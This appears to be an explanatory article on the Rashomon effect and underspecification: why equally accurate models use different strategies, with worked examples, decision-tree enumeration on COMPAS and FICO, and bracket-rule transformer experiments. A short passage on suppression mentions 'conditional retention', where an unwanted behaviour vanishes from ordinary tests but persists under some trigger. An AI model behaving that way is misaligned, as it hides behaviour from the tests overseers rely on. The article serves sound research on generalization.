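# How many equally accurate models reason differently, and what that means for intended generalization

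## What it means for equally accurate models to differ

A machine-learning model is a function from inputs to outputs, and training is a search for a function that fits a set of examples. The examples seldom determine a single function. Many functions can fit them about equally well, compute their outputs in different ways, and disagree on inputs unlike the examples. Developers usually test a model on fresh data from the same source as the training data, where these functions all score about the same, so the disagreement tends to appear only once the model is in use.

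Suppose a classifier learns from photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass. It can score about equally well by detecting the cow or by detecting the grass. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three pictures of cows through a commercial image-labeling service. The service labeled the cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. It labeled another beach picture "mammal" but not "cow".

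Three pictures are weak evidence, so Beery and colleagues also ran a controlled test with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest. It mislabeled 19.06 percent of new pictures from those sites and 41.04 percent of pictures from nine other sites in the same region, with the same kinds of animals. Cropping every picture to a box around the animal cut the error rates to 8.14 and 19.56 percent, but the ratio between them rose. The scenery behind the animal therefore probably doesn't fully explain the higher error at new sites, since lighting, camera type and viewing angle also differ between sites. The experiment measures how much accuracy falls at a new site but doesn't show which features the classifier relied on.

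### Strategies, shortcuts and intentions

A model's strategy is the features it uses and the rule that turns them into an output. Two models, such as a cow detector and a grass detector, can give the same outputs on an entire dataset while using different strategies. The intended strategy is the one that produces the outputs the developers want on new inputs. Intended generalization means behaving as that strategy would on inputs outside the training data. A proxy is a feature or goal that correlates with the intended one in training but can stop doing so later. A proxy that a classifier relies on, such as the grass, is usually called a shortcut.

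*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example using drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features can therefore be used to tell them apart: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and position. A plain three-layer network did very well on new images with the same placement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched category, which showed that it had learned to use position.

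Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on new data from the same source as the training data (in-distribution data) but fails on data from a different source (out-of-distribution data). The intended rule works on both. They add that what counts as the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Nothing in the drawings makes shape the right answer, and someone who wanted to sort them by layout would call shape the shortcut. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) remark in *Predicting is not Understanding* that it can be sensible to put color ahead of shape for traffic signs.

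Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) list three in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*: a feature that fails when the data source changes, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can overturn. Grass as a cue for cows meets the first two, since it fails when the cow is on a beach and does not cause a photograph to contain a cow. It is much less clear that grass meets the third, because a meadow is a large, stable part of a picture. The first definition is the one that matters for intended generalization.

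### The near-optimal set

The cow detector and the grass detector belong to a set with an exact definition. Let F be the class of functions that training can choose from. Let L(f) be the average loss of a function f on the data, a number for how badly its outputs miss their targets, and let L* be the lowest loss that any function in F achieves. For a small tolerance ε > 0, the near-optimal set is

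R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }.

Much of the literature calls this set of models the Rashomon set, though definitions vary. Coupkova and Boutin (2024), in *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets*, define L* as the greatest lower bound of the loss, since an infinite class may have no single best member. They also distinguish the set for a finite sample from the set for the whole source of the data. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure the tolerance from a reference model, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict the severity of an injury. Under both definitions, whether a model belongs to the set depends on the class, the loss, the source of data and the tolerance. The set's measured size also depends on how one weights the models.

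None of these definitions constrains how models perform on data from other sources, so, as Teney and colleagues note, a Rashomon set can include both models that do well out of distribution and models that do badly. Underspecification means that the data and the training objective leave several strategies equally good. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) apply the term to the whole training pipeline, which is underspecified if it could return many models with similar loss on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

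The problem with cow classifiers also arises when language models learn values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chat transcripts that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences fit both a taste for affordable things and a taste for American things. They first trained two copies of one model on different explanatory documents, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese transcripts. Afterward, one copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the other endorsed more pro-American political opinions.

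### Where the name comes from

Many different equations of the same class often reach about the same minimum error. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named this pattern after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses tell conflicting stories about one crime. In regression, for example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and usually many of the resulting equations have an error within 1 percent of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations. Together they use 14 different variables, and only variable 8 appears in more than one equation, with a weight of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other. He also found the pattern in neural networks, where training a small network 100 times from different random weights led to 32 distinct minima with about equal test error.

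Breiman worried that two statisticians could fit the same data, pass the same checks and reach different accounts of nature, with no way to tell from the data who was right. Fisher and colleagues then studied the whole set of good models, as the range of effective prediction strategies open to an analyst. D'Amour and colleagues examined how such models behave outside the data used to fit and check them.

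### Two inputs that always agree

Models in the near-optimal set can disagree on new inputs, as a small example shows. A model receives two numbers, x1 and x2, and outputs w1·x1 + w2·x2. In each training example, x1, x2 and the target are all the same number x. The output is then (w1 + w2)·x, so every model with w1 + w2 = 1 has zero loss. On the input (1, −1), these models output w1 − w2, which equals 2·w1 − 1 because w2 = 1 − w1. As w1 goes from 0 to 1, the output goes from −1 to 1. The correct output is 1 if the developers intended the model to return x1 and −1 if they intended x2, so a model that averages the two inputs, and therefore outputs 0, is wrong in either case.

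Allowing a loss of up to ε, instead of requiring the minimum, changes little. With squared error and inputs whose mean square is 1, the loss is (1 − w1 − w2)². The near-optimal weights form a strip in the plane where w1 + w2 is within √ε of 1. For ε = 0.01, the sum can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1. A smaller ε makes the strip narrower but not shorter, and adding a million examples with x1 = x2 doesn't shorten it either. A single example with input (1, −1) and target 1 does shorten it, because only w1 = 1 and w2 = 0 fits both that example and the others exactly.

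One can also detect the difference in strategy without choosing a particular new input. Fisher and colleagues replace x1 in each example with the x1 of another example chosen at random, then divide the loss after the swap by the loss before it. If the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise in the target has variance 1, this ratio is 1 + 2·w1² for the models with w1 + w2 = 1. It is 1 for a model that ignores x1 and 3 for a model that uses only x1. The swap works because it produces pairs in which x1 and x2 differ, and the training data had no such pairs.

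Counting models, comparing their outputs and comparing their strategies are separate measurements. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) made all three on the same networks and found that models in a larger near-optimal set do not necessarily disagree more about predictions or the evidence behind them.

### Why there are several good models

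Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, sorts the causes into statistical, structural and procedural sources.

The statistical sources of apparently equal accuracy are small samples and noise. A model's loss on n examples can differ from its expected loss by an amount of order √(d/n), where d is the capacity of the model class, so models whose expected losses differ by less than this look equally accurate. Quadrupling the data halves this margin. Suppose x1 and x2 in the example above each had variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, instead of being equal, and the target were x1 plus noise. The model that uses only x2 would then have an expected loss 0.02 higher than the model that uses only x1, and it may take a large sample to detect that difference.

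Noise also has an indirect effect. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that it worsens test performance, which pushes analysts toward simpler model classes, where a larger share of the models are about equally good. Rudin adds that problems without noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, may show the effect less. Even so, a lack of noise doesn't rule out the problem with cows and grass. The example with two equal inputs has no noise, and infinitely many models fit it perfectly.

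Structural sources persist however much data of the same kind is collected. Parikh includes among them loss functions with several separate minima and quantities that the available data cannot determine. The two equal inputs are an example of the latter, as is a case from epidemiology that D'Amour and colleagues work through. In a standard model of an epidemic, infections at first grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. Growth is 0.3 per day if β = 1.3 and D = 1, and also if β = 0.4 and D = 10. At the epidemic's peak, however, about 3 percent of the population is infectious in the first case and about 40 percent in the second. Clinical data on how long patients stay infectious would help distinguish the two cases, but more counts from the same early weeks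 would not.

Procedural sources are the choices and limits of training, such as the starting weights, the order of the data, when to stop, and which functions to allow. (The term "procedural multiplicity" sometimes has a different meaning, that models perform equally well but have different internal mechanisms.) The effect of the starting weights can be calculated exactly in the example with two equal inputs. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves the weights in small steps that lower the loss. Because x1 = x2 in every example, each step changes w1 and w2 by the same amount, so w1 − w2, which is the output on (1, −1), stays constant. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3, and the output on the new input is 0.4, the same as before training. If both weights start at zero, both end at 0.5, and the output is 0.

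Structural sources matter most for intended generalization because they determine whether the training data can separate the intended strategy from the alternatives. More data reduces statistical multiplicity. Procedural choices select one of the remaining models, which may happen to use the intended strategy, but an in-distribution test cannot confirm that it does. Parikh concludes that only different data or added assumptions can resolve structural multiplicity, and the existing data cannot test those assumptions. Scale alone does not provide the different data needed. Geirhos and colleagues observe that very large image collections still contain systematic biases and, with them, many shortcuts.

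Some structural differences between models don't affect generalization. For example, reordering the ten neurons in one layer of a network, along with their connections, gives 3,628,800 arrangements of weights that all compute the same function, so their outputs match on every input. Structural differences matter for generalization only when they change the output for some input outside the training data.

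### When the intended strategy is not in the set

So far the intended strategy has been one of the near-optimal ones, but it does not have to be. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around lesions they think cancerous. The marks carry a doctor's judgment, which may rest on information that is not in the image, so the most accurate model on that data has to use them. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, using "structural" in a different sense from Parikh. In an underspecified failure, a model can get the best score with or without the spurious feature.

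The remedy depends on which of these cases a developer faces. If ignoring the ink lowers accuracy by more than the tolerance allows, none of the near-optimal models is the intended one, and the developer must change the data or accept a lower score. The cow photographs could be either case. A model can do without the grass if every cow is in plain view, but the grass adds information if many cows are distant or half hidden.

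Three separate questions remain. How many near-optimal models are there, and how much do their strategies vary? Which of these models does training produce, given its inductive bias (whatever makes it more likely to produce some strategies than others that fit equally well)? What is the effect of suppression, in which developers change the data, loss, reward or activations to stop a model from using one unwanted strategy?

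With two inputs, suppressing x2 by forcing w2 to zero leaves only the model with w1 = 1. If a third input, x3, also always equals the other two, forcing w2 to zero leaves every model with w1 + w3 = 1. Training may then settle on x1, or reliance may shift to x3, which is substitution. Larger models can also show conditional retention, in which the unwanted behavior disappears from ordinary tests but persists under some trigger or context. The result of suppression therefore depends heavily on how many rival strategies the data allow. For small enough model classes, researchers can list and examine every near-optimal model.

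## Exhaustive counts in small model classes

A decision tree classifies an input by asking yes-or-no questions about its features until it reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. Small trees are among the few kinds of model that researchers can list completely, although there are a great many of them. Suppose that every feature is binary, no path asks the same question twice, and each leaf predicts the majority label of the examples that reach it. A tree is then either a single leaf or one of p questions followed by two smaller trees, so the number of trees of depth at most d is

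N(d, p) = 1 + p · N(d − 1, p − 1)², with N(0, p) = 1.

With 20 features, this comes to about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ at depth 4 and about 2.6 × 10³⁸ at depth 5. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) cite the depth-4 figure in *ArborEnum*.

No computer can score that many trees one at a time, so a program called TreeFARMS skips large families of trees after proving that none of them can be near-optimal. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced the program and used it to produce the first complete lists of near-optimal trees for real datasets.

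### How the search works

TreeFARMS scores a tree by the share of examples it misclassifies plus a penalty λ for each leaf. A tree is near-optimal if its score is at most (1 + ε) times the best score, so the tolerance covers size as well as errors. For example, if the best score is 0.40, λ is 0.01 and ε is 5 percent, the cutoff is 0.42, and a tree that makes as many errors as the best one can have up to two more leaves.

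The program searches by branch and bound. It grows trees from the root, and each partial tree has some finished leaves and some that the program may still split. At best, the unfinished part will add no errors, so every completion scores at least the errors in the finished leaves plus λ times the current number of leaves. If this sum exceeds the cutoff, the program discards the partial tree and all its completions.

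A sharper bound uses examples that have identical features but different labels. Any tree gives them all the same prediction, so it must get some of them wrong. For example, a partial tree with five leaves whose finished leaves misclassify 35 percent of the examples has a bound of 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.40, under the cutoff of 0.42. If identical examples with different labels force errors on another 3 percent in the unfinished part, the bound rises to 0.43 and the program can stop extending the tree. A search for the single best tree uses similar bounds but lowers its cutoff whenever it finds a better tree. TreeFARMS keeps the cutoff fixed, so it doesn't discard any near-optimal trees.

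The resulting list can be too long to store tree by tree, so the program groups subtrees that have equal scores. In an example by Xin and colleagues, the root question has five possible subtrees on the left, with three different scores, and three on the right, with two different scores. These combine into 15 trees, but the program only has to check six sums. One sum is over the cutoff, which rules out one tree and leaves 14.

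Later programs are much faster. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents SORTeD, which lists trees from best to worst and can stop at any point. At a fixed tolerance, it returns the whole set up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) presents PRAXIS, which is faster still but isn't guaranteed to find the whole set. On the Churn dataset, which has 472 binary features, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and SORTeD took more than 34 hours.

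All of these programs need binary features, so an analyst must first replace a number such as age with a set of yes-or-no cutoffs. ArborEnum uses the order of the cutoffs to rule some of them out. Moving a cutoff past k examples can change the best achievable score, measured in errors, by at most k. If the budget is 75 and one cutoff has a best score of 85, every cutoff fewer than 10 examples away also exceeds the budget. On the Bike dataset, the exact version of ArborEnum took 23 minutes and SORTeD took 24 hours. On the Helena dataset, which has about 1.5 million possible cutoffs, only the approximate versions finished within 100 hours and 128 gigabytes of memory.

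### Counts on the COMPAS data

The dataset that researchers have counted most often is COMPAS, which covers 6,907 people released from prison. The label is whether police arrested the person again within two years. Xin and colleagues reduced the features to 12 yes-or-no questions about age, sex and criminal record. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *TimberTrek*, built a tool for browsing the resulting trees. The number of near-optimal trees depends heavily on the settings:

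| Tolerance | Penalty per leaf | Near-optimal trees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01 | 1,365 | Wang and colleagues |
| 10% | 0.01 | about 265,000 | Xin and colleagues |
| 15% | 0.005 | about 10¹² | Xin and colleagues |

Doubling the tolerance from 5 to 10 percent multiplies the count by almost 200. Parikh writes that more than 1,000 COMPAS trees are within 1 percent of the optimum, but the 1,365 trees in *TimberTrek* are within 5 percent.

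All 1,365 of these trees use the number of prior crimes, and more than half split on it first. They vary more in which other features they use. Only 33 trees, or 2.4 percent, use neither age nor sex. A developer who wanted such a tree could have one with almost no loss of accuracy, but would be unlikely to get it by picking at random. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a dataset of car ratings. All 911 near-optimal trees began with either seating capacity or safety, and nearly all used both in their first two splits, then combined other features in many ways.

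The trees are trained to predict arrests, which are a proxy for crimes. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) object that an arrest is not a conviction and that arrest rates often differ between demographic groups. All 1,365 trees predict arrests well, and a longer list of trees fit to the same labels would not help identify the one that best predicts crimes.

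### Measuring size and disagreement

The Rashomon ratio is the number of near-optimal models divided by the number of models in the class. With 12 binary features, there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ trees of depth 4 or less. At most 265,000 of them are within 10 percent of the optimum on COMPAS, a ratio of no more than 2 in 10 billion. A class can therefore contain many near-optimal models even when they are a tiny share of it. A variant, the pattern Rashomon ratio, counts models as one if they make the same predictions on the whole dataset.

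Two other measures count the predictions that depend on the choice of model. Ambiguity is the share of examples on which at least two near-optimal models disagree. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if a developer replaced a reference model with one other model from the set.

Suppose models A, B and C each classify ten people and get seven right. A is wrong about people 1, 3 and 4. B differs from A only on people 1 and 2, where it corrects one error and makes another. C differs from A only on people 3 to 6, where it corrects two errors and makes two. The prediction depends on the model for six of the ten people, so ambiguity is 60 percent. Replacing A with B changes two predictions and replacing it with C changes four. Discrepancy is the larger change, 40 percent.

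Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree. With two labels, one of the models must be wrong wherever they differ, so the share of cases where they differ cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. The limit is 60 percent for two models that are each wrong 30 percent of the time, which B and C reach, and 2 percent for two models with 1 percent error.

Rashomon capacity applies to models that output probabilities. It measures, in bits, how much the predicted label for one input depends on the model. If we choose a model at random and then draw a label with the probability that model assigns, the capacity is the mutual information between the model and the label, under the weighting of models that makes it largest. If one model puts the chance of rearrest at 0.4 and another at 0.6, the capacity is 0.03 bits. With 0.1 and 0.9, it is 0.53 bits. Ambiguity would treat the two cases alike,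 since the predicted label changes in both.

Parikh cites a 2020 study by Marx, Calmon and Ustun in which the choice of model changed the classification of more than 10 percent of individuals. In a newer study, Singh and Castillo used records of 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons to search for simple point-scoring models that predict return to prison under a new sentence with similar accuracy. They found many with different weights, but these models agreed on individuals substantially more often than in the worst case they had derived. Their search did not list every near-optimal model, so others might disagree more.

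Larger sets of near-optimal models do not always show more disagreement about individual predictions. When Apicella and colleagues retrained networks, varying the starting weights often produced smaller near-optimal sets than varying the data order, but more disagreement.

### Which variables good models use

Model class reliance measures how much strategies vary within the set of near-optimal models. It is the range of the swap ratio from the previous section (loss after scrambling a variable, divided by loss before) across all those models. In the example with two equal inputs, the range for x1 is 1 to 3 if the weights lie between 0 and 1.

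Fisher and colleagues introduced the measure, and Xin and colleagues computed it exactly for trees because they had the full list. They add the leaf penalty to both losses. Among trees within 5 percent of the optimum on COMPAS, variables for prior crimes had high maximums, so at least some good trees rely on them heavily. In a survey about coupons for bars, two variables for how often a person visits bars had the highest minimums and maximums. Every good tree there depends on at least some of the same information, so choosing another one would not remove that reliance.

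The FICO data show more variety. FICO, a credit-scoring company, provided them for a 2018 competition on explaining black-box models, whose workings are hard to follow. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of model on the 23 variables to predict whether a person defaults on a loan. They scrambled three of the variables in turn: an external risk estimate, the number of recent credit inquiries, and the share of available revolving credit in use.

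| Model | Test accuracy | Risk estimate | Recent inquiries | Credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.723 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 0.727 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 0.738 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The last three columns give the ratio of losses. Scrambling the risk estimate raises the loss of the boosted trees by 18 percent and that of the additive model by 1 percent, although the two differ in accuracy by less than the variation between test samples. If the company that supplies the estimate changed its formula, the loss of the boosted trees would probably rise much more than that of the additive model. The comparison covers only four models from different classes, not an exhaustive list from one class, and a ratio near 1 can also mean that the model gets much the same information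 from a related variable. For trees alone, Xin and colleagues took a little over an hour to list about 81,000 within 10 percent of the optimum on a version of this dataset with 17 binary features.

### Noise and the size of the set

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributes the large number of good models for data like these to randomness in the outcomes. Whether someone is arrested or defaults on a loan depends partly on events that no record contains. The paper's argument has four steps.

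1. Noise makes the loss more variable. If a model is wrong 10 percent of the time and chance flips 20 percent of the labels, it will be wrong 26 percent of the time. The variance of its loss, which is the error rate times one minus the error rate, rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. Higher variance lets training performance drift further from performance on new data. For n examples, the main term in their bound on this gap grows with √(σ²/n), where σ² is the largest variance among the good models.
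3. Analysts notice the gap when they validate their models, and they switch to a simpler class. When the researchers added label noise to four real datasets, cross-validation selected shallower trees.
4. In a simpler class, a larger share of the models is near-optimal. The researchers observed this on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. As trees get deeper, bad trees multiply exponentially faster than good ones.

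The conclusion is about the Rashomon ratio, the share of good models in a class, which can rise even as the number of good models falls. With 20 features, for example, going from depth 4 to depth 3 cuts the class from about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees to about 9.4 × 10⁸. The argument also depends on what analysts do in step 3. A shorter version of the argument is more useful for understanding how much strategies vary. Semenova and colleagues measured the average difference between the distinct sets of predictions that near-optimal models make, and found that it tends to grow with label noise even when the class stays the same.

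One reason is that label noise shrinks the differences in error between models. If random noise flips a share ρ of the labels, a model with error L on the clean labels has error ρ + (1 − 2ρ)·L on the noisy ones, so the gap in error between any two models is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. With 20 percent of the labels flipped, a model that trails the best by 1.5 percentage points on clean labels trails it by only 0.9 points on noisy ones, and a tolerance of 1 point admits it. A tolerance set as a percentage of the lowest error admits still more models, because that error is higher on noisy data.

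The same arithmetic can make a set very small. On the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress, Xin and colleagues found exactly one tree within 15 percent of the optimum. Votes predict party well, so the best score is low and 15 percent of it is a small tolerance. If the best tree had two leaves and 4 percent error, its score would be 0.06 and the tolerance 0.009, less than the penalty for one more leaf. Rudin and colleagues add that sets can be extremely small when a complicated function generates the labels without noise, since few models in a simple class can match it.

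Sources disagree about data whose classes are far apart, such as the handwritten digits in MNIST. Rudin and colleagues expect a large set of accurate models because almost any method does well, whereas Parikh lists wide separation among the conditions that reduce multiplicity. Both can be right if they are measuring different things. Many boundaries fit into a wide gap between classes, so the set of functions is large. But models with very low error can hardly disagree on the data, so ambiguity is low. They can still disagree about inputs inside the gap, where there are no examples to test them.

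### Duplicates, cutoffs and missing inputs

Many trees in these lists differ only in form. A tree that predicts "yes" when two conditions both hold can check either condition first, so a count of trees includes both versions. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) converted each tree to a minimal logical formula and counted the distinct formulas. They used trees of depth 3 or less with scores within 0.02 of the best.

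| Dataset | All trees | Without pointless splits | Distinct logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

A pointless split is a final question whose two answers lead to the same prediction. Between 80 and 92 percent of the trees are duplicates, but thousands of distinct rules remain for two of the four datasets. Duplicates add no new predictions, so they don't affect ambiguity or discrepancy, but they distort averages over the set because a rule that can be written in many ways gets more weight. When McTavish and colleagues removed duplicates from one such average on COMPAS, age and juvenile crimes became less important and prior crimes became more important.

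The analyst's choice of cutoffs can distort a count in the other direction. On eight datasets, Heile and colleagues started with no cutoffs on numerical features and gradually added them. With coarse cutoffs, they missed many trees, some of the variables that good trees use, and some of the people for whom good trees give conflicting predictions. The important variables usually appeared early, but the number of people with conflicting predictions took longer to level off. If the models in a set rarely conflict, coarse cutoffs may therefore be part of the reason.

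Ambiguity and discrepancy cover only inputs in the dataset, which is a more serious limitation for intended generalization. Two trees with different logic can agree on every person in COMPAS and differ on a combination of features that nobody in the data has. Twelve binary features allow at most 4,096 combinations, so researchers could compare all the near-optimal trees on the combinations missing from the data. Xin and colleagues ran a milder test, removing 1 percent of the examples, all from one group, such as people above a certain income. Trees that did well on the full data usually still did well on the remaining data. But removing 1 percent of the examples can change an error rate by at most one percentage point, so this result is weak evidence about larger changes.

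Complete lists also exist for some other simple classes, such as rule lists, but not for the networks that process images and text. Faster computation is unlikely to make such lists possible for those networks soon. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) report that leading solvers for one broad family of exact search problems have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s. But adding just one level of depth multiplies the number of possible trees on 20 features by more than 10¹⁹.

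For larger models, researchers usually train repeatedly and compare the results. With trees, they can check how much of the set this finds. Xin and colleagues gave several standard methods about as much time as TreeFARMS had taken. On FICO, a common tree-building algorithm, rerun on random subsets of the data, found about 200 of the 81,000 near-optimal trees, and random forests found about 12,000. On COMPAS, with three seconds to run, neither method found more than about 200 of 265,000. These methods do not optimize the same score as TreeFARMS, which partly explains why they found so few. Still, repeated training gives only a lower limit on the number of distinct strategies in the set, and that limit may be far below the true number.

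## Retraining experiments: same test score, different behavior on new inputs

In a retraining experiment, researchers train the same network several times, changing only something that should not matter, such as the seed that sets a run's random choices. After checking that the copies score about equally on familiar data, they compare them on unfamiliar data. If the copies behave differently there, training did not determine that behavior. D'Amour and colleagues applied this design in 2020 to models for photographs, medical images, text and patient records. They call the test "conservative" because other near-optimal models may differ even when the retrained copies behave alike.

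One experiment used ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Fifty copies that differed only in their random seed labeled 75.9 percent of ordinary test photographs correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as much. When the photographs were altered in brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on altered ones.

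The copies also disagreed more often on unfamiliar photographs. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, two copies gave different labels 51 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for ImageNet photographs of the same categories. But accuracy on ObjectNet was only 26 percent, and copies that make more errors can disagree more often. The spread in accuracy on pixelated photographs is therefore better evidence that the copies differ systematically, though it doesn't show which features each copy uses. To find that out, researchers have used artificial tasks that can be solved by more than one rule, with the rules known in advance.

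### Two rules for strings of brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to accept or reject strings of brackets (*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*). The equal-count rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones, so each closing bracket has an earlier partner. The table applies both rules, and a cruder one that checks only the first bracket, to five strings.

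| String | Equal count | Nesting | First bracket | Kind of string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | accept | accept | accept | familiar |
| `(())((` | reject | reject | accept | familiar |
| `))()` | reject | reject | reject | familiar |
| `())(` | accept | reject | accept | new |
| `)()(` | accept | reject | reject | new |

Every training string satisfies both rules or neither, so a model can fit the data perfectly with either rule. The 1,000 new strings all have equal counts but bad nesting, so a model accepts all of them if it follows the equal-count rule and none if it follows the nesting rule.

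The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly during training. For each of the 18 combinations, Li and colleagues trained 15 models with different starting weights and data orders. All 270 reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar strings. On the new strings, the models fell into three clusters. Models in the first accepted nearly every string, those in the second rejected most strings, and those in the third judged strings by their first bracket.

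| Layers (90 models each) | Accepted every new string | Went by the first bracket | Rejected at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

These strict categories cover only 112 of the 270 models. Many of the others came close to one rule without following it exactly, and only three models rejected every new string. Models in the nesting cluster therefore have a strong tendency to follow the nesting rule, but they don't always follow it. Three-layer models varied the most.

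Depth had a large effect, with no one-layer model learning the nesting rule and two-layer models tending to learn it more than three-layer models did. The number of heads made no significant difference. Weight decay favored the equal-count rule in networks with one or three layers but the nesting rule in networks with two, so a developer could not have used it as a general fix for models that learned the wrong rule. Even with these settings fixed, changing only the starting weights or only the data order often moved the share of rejected strings by ten percentage points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90.

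Li and colleagues had not built the first-bracket rule into the task. The rule would be only about 75 percent accurate on familiar data, since it accepts every good string but also half of the bad ones. The 18 models that used it on new strings must therefore have done something else on familiar ones. Li and colleagues suggest that training first builds a crude first-bracket check and later suppresses it, but only on the kind of strings that the training data contain. Consistent with this explanation, many one-layer models that ended up with the equal-count rule seemed to pass through a first-bracket phase earlier in training. The results on weight decay also fit. Other researchers have found that weight decay removes leftover mechanisms of this sort, and all 18 models came from the 30 one-layer networks trained without it. All 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay learned the equal-count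 rule.

A single rule can also produce the same behavior by accepting only strings that have equal counts and start with an opening bracket. This rule makes no errors on the training data, where every good string starts with an opening bracket and every bad string has unequal counts. On the new strings the counts are always equal, so only the first bracket matters. The near-optimal set therefore contains combinations of rules as well as the two rules the researchers had in mind.

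### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues then asked whether they could predict a model's behavior on new strings by inspecting it only on familiar ones. They looked at attention, the weights that determine how much information each position in a transformer takes from earlier positions. In the string `())(`, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones goes 1, 0, −1, 0. The third bracket, where the count falls below zero, violates the nesting rule. Some attention heads separated such brackets from the rest by giving all of them more weight, or all of them less. If a head did this on at least 80 percent of the relevant familiar strings, Li and colleagues classified the head as hierarchical and predicted that its model would follow the nesting rule.

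Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. The method identified only 68 percent of the models that leaned toward nesting. Some models can evidently apply the nesting rule without such a head, so different internal computations can produce the same behavior.

A more demanding comparison is with what a developer would know without looking inside the model. Li and colleagues scored predictors by how often they rank a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

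| Predictor | Settings seen before | Settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Depth and weight decay predict the rule better than attention does if other models with the same settings are available. For a combination nobody has tried, the settings are almost useless and attention still helps. The general statistics, such as how concentrated the attention is, did slightly better than the hierarchical heads and don't require a definition of a nesting violation. However, they do require a set of models whose behavior on new strings is already known, and a developer with such a set can usually test the model on those strings directly. The method would be more useful where new inputs are hard to produce in advance, but nobody has shown yet that it works there.

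The attention patterns predict the models' behavior but do not simply cause it. Li and colleagues replaced each model's attention with uniform weights and tested it again. Models with heads that consistently put more weight on violations then rejected fewer of the badly nested strings, as expected if those heads help apply the nesting rule. But most hierarchical heads put weight on violations only when the string ended with too many closing brackets, and otherwise put it on the remaining brackets. Models with these heads rejected more of the badly nested strings after the change, so the heads had been making the models less likely to follow the nesting rule, even though their presence predicted that the models would follow it.

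Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or that they may help on familiar strings and malfunction on new ones. Accuracy on familiar strings can't show which explanation is right, since it fell by only 0.6 percent on average when attention became uniform. A developer who removed these heads because they appear alongside the nesting rule would have strengthened that rule, and the standard test score would hardly have changed.

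### How the data decide between rules

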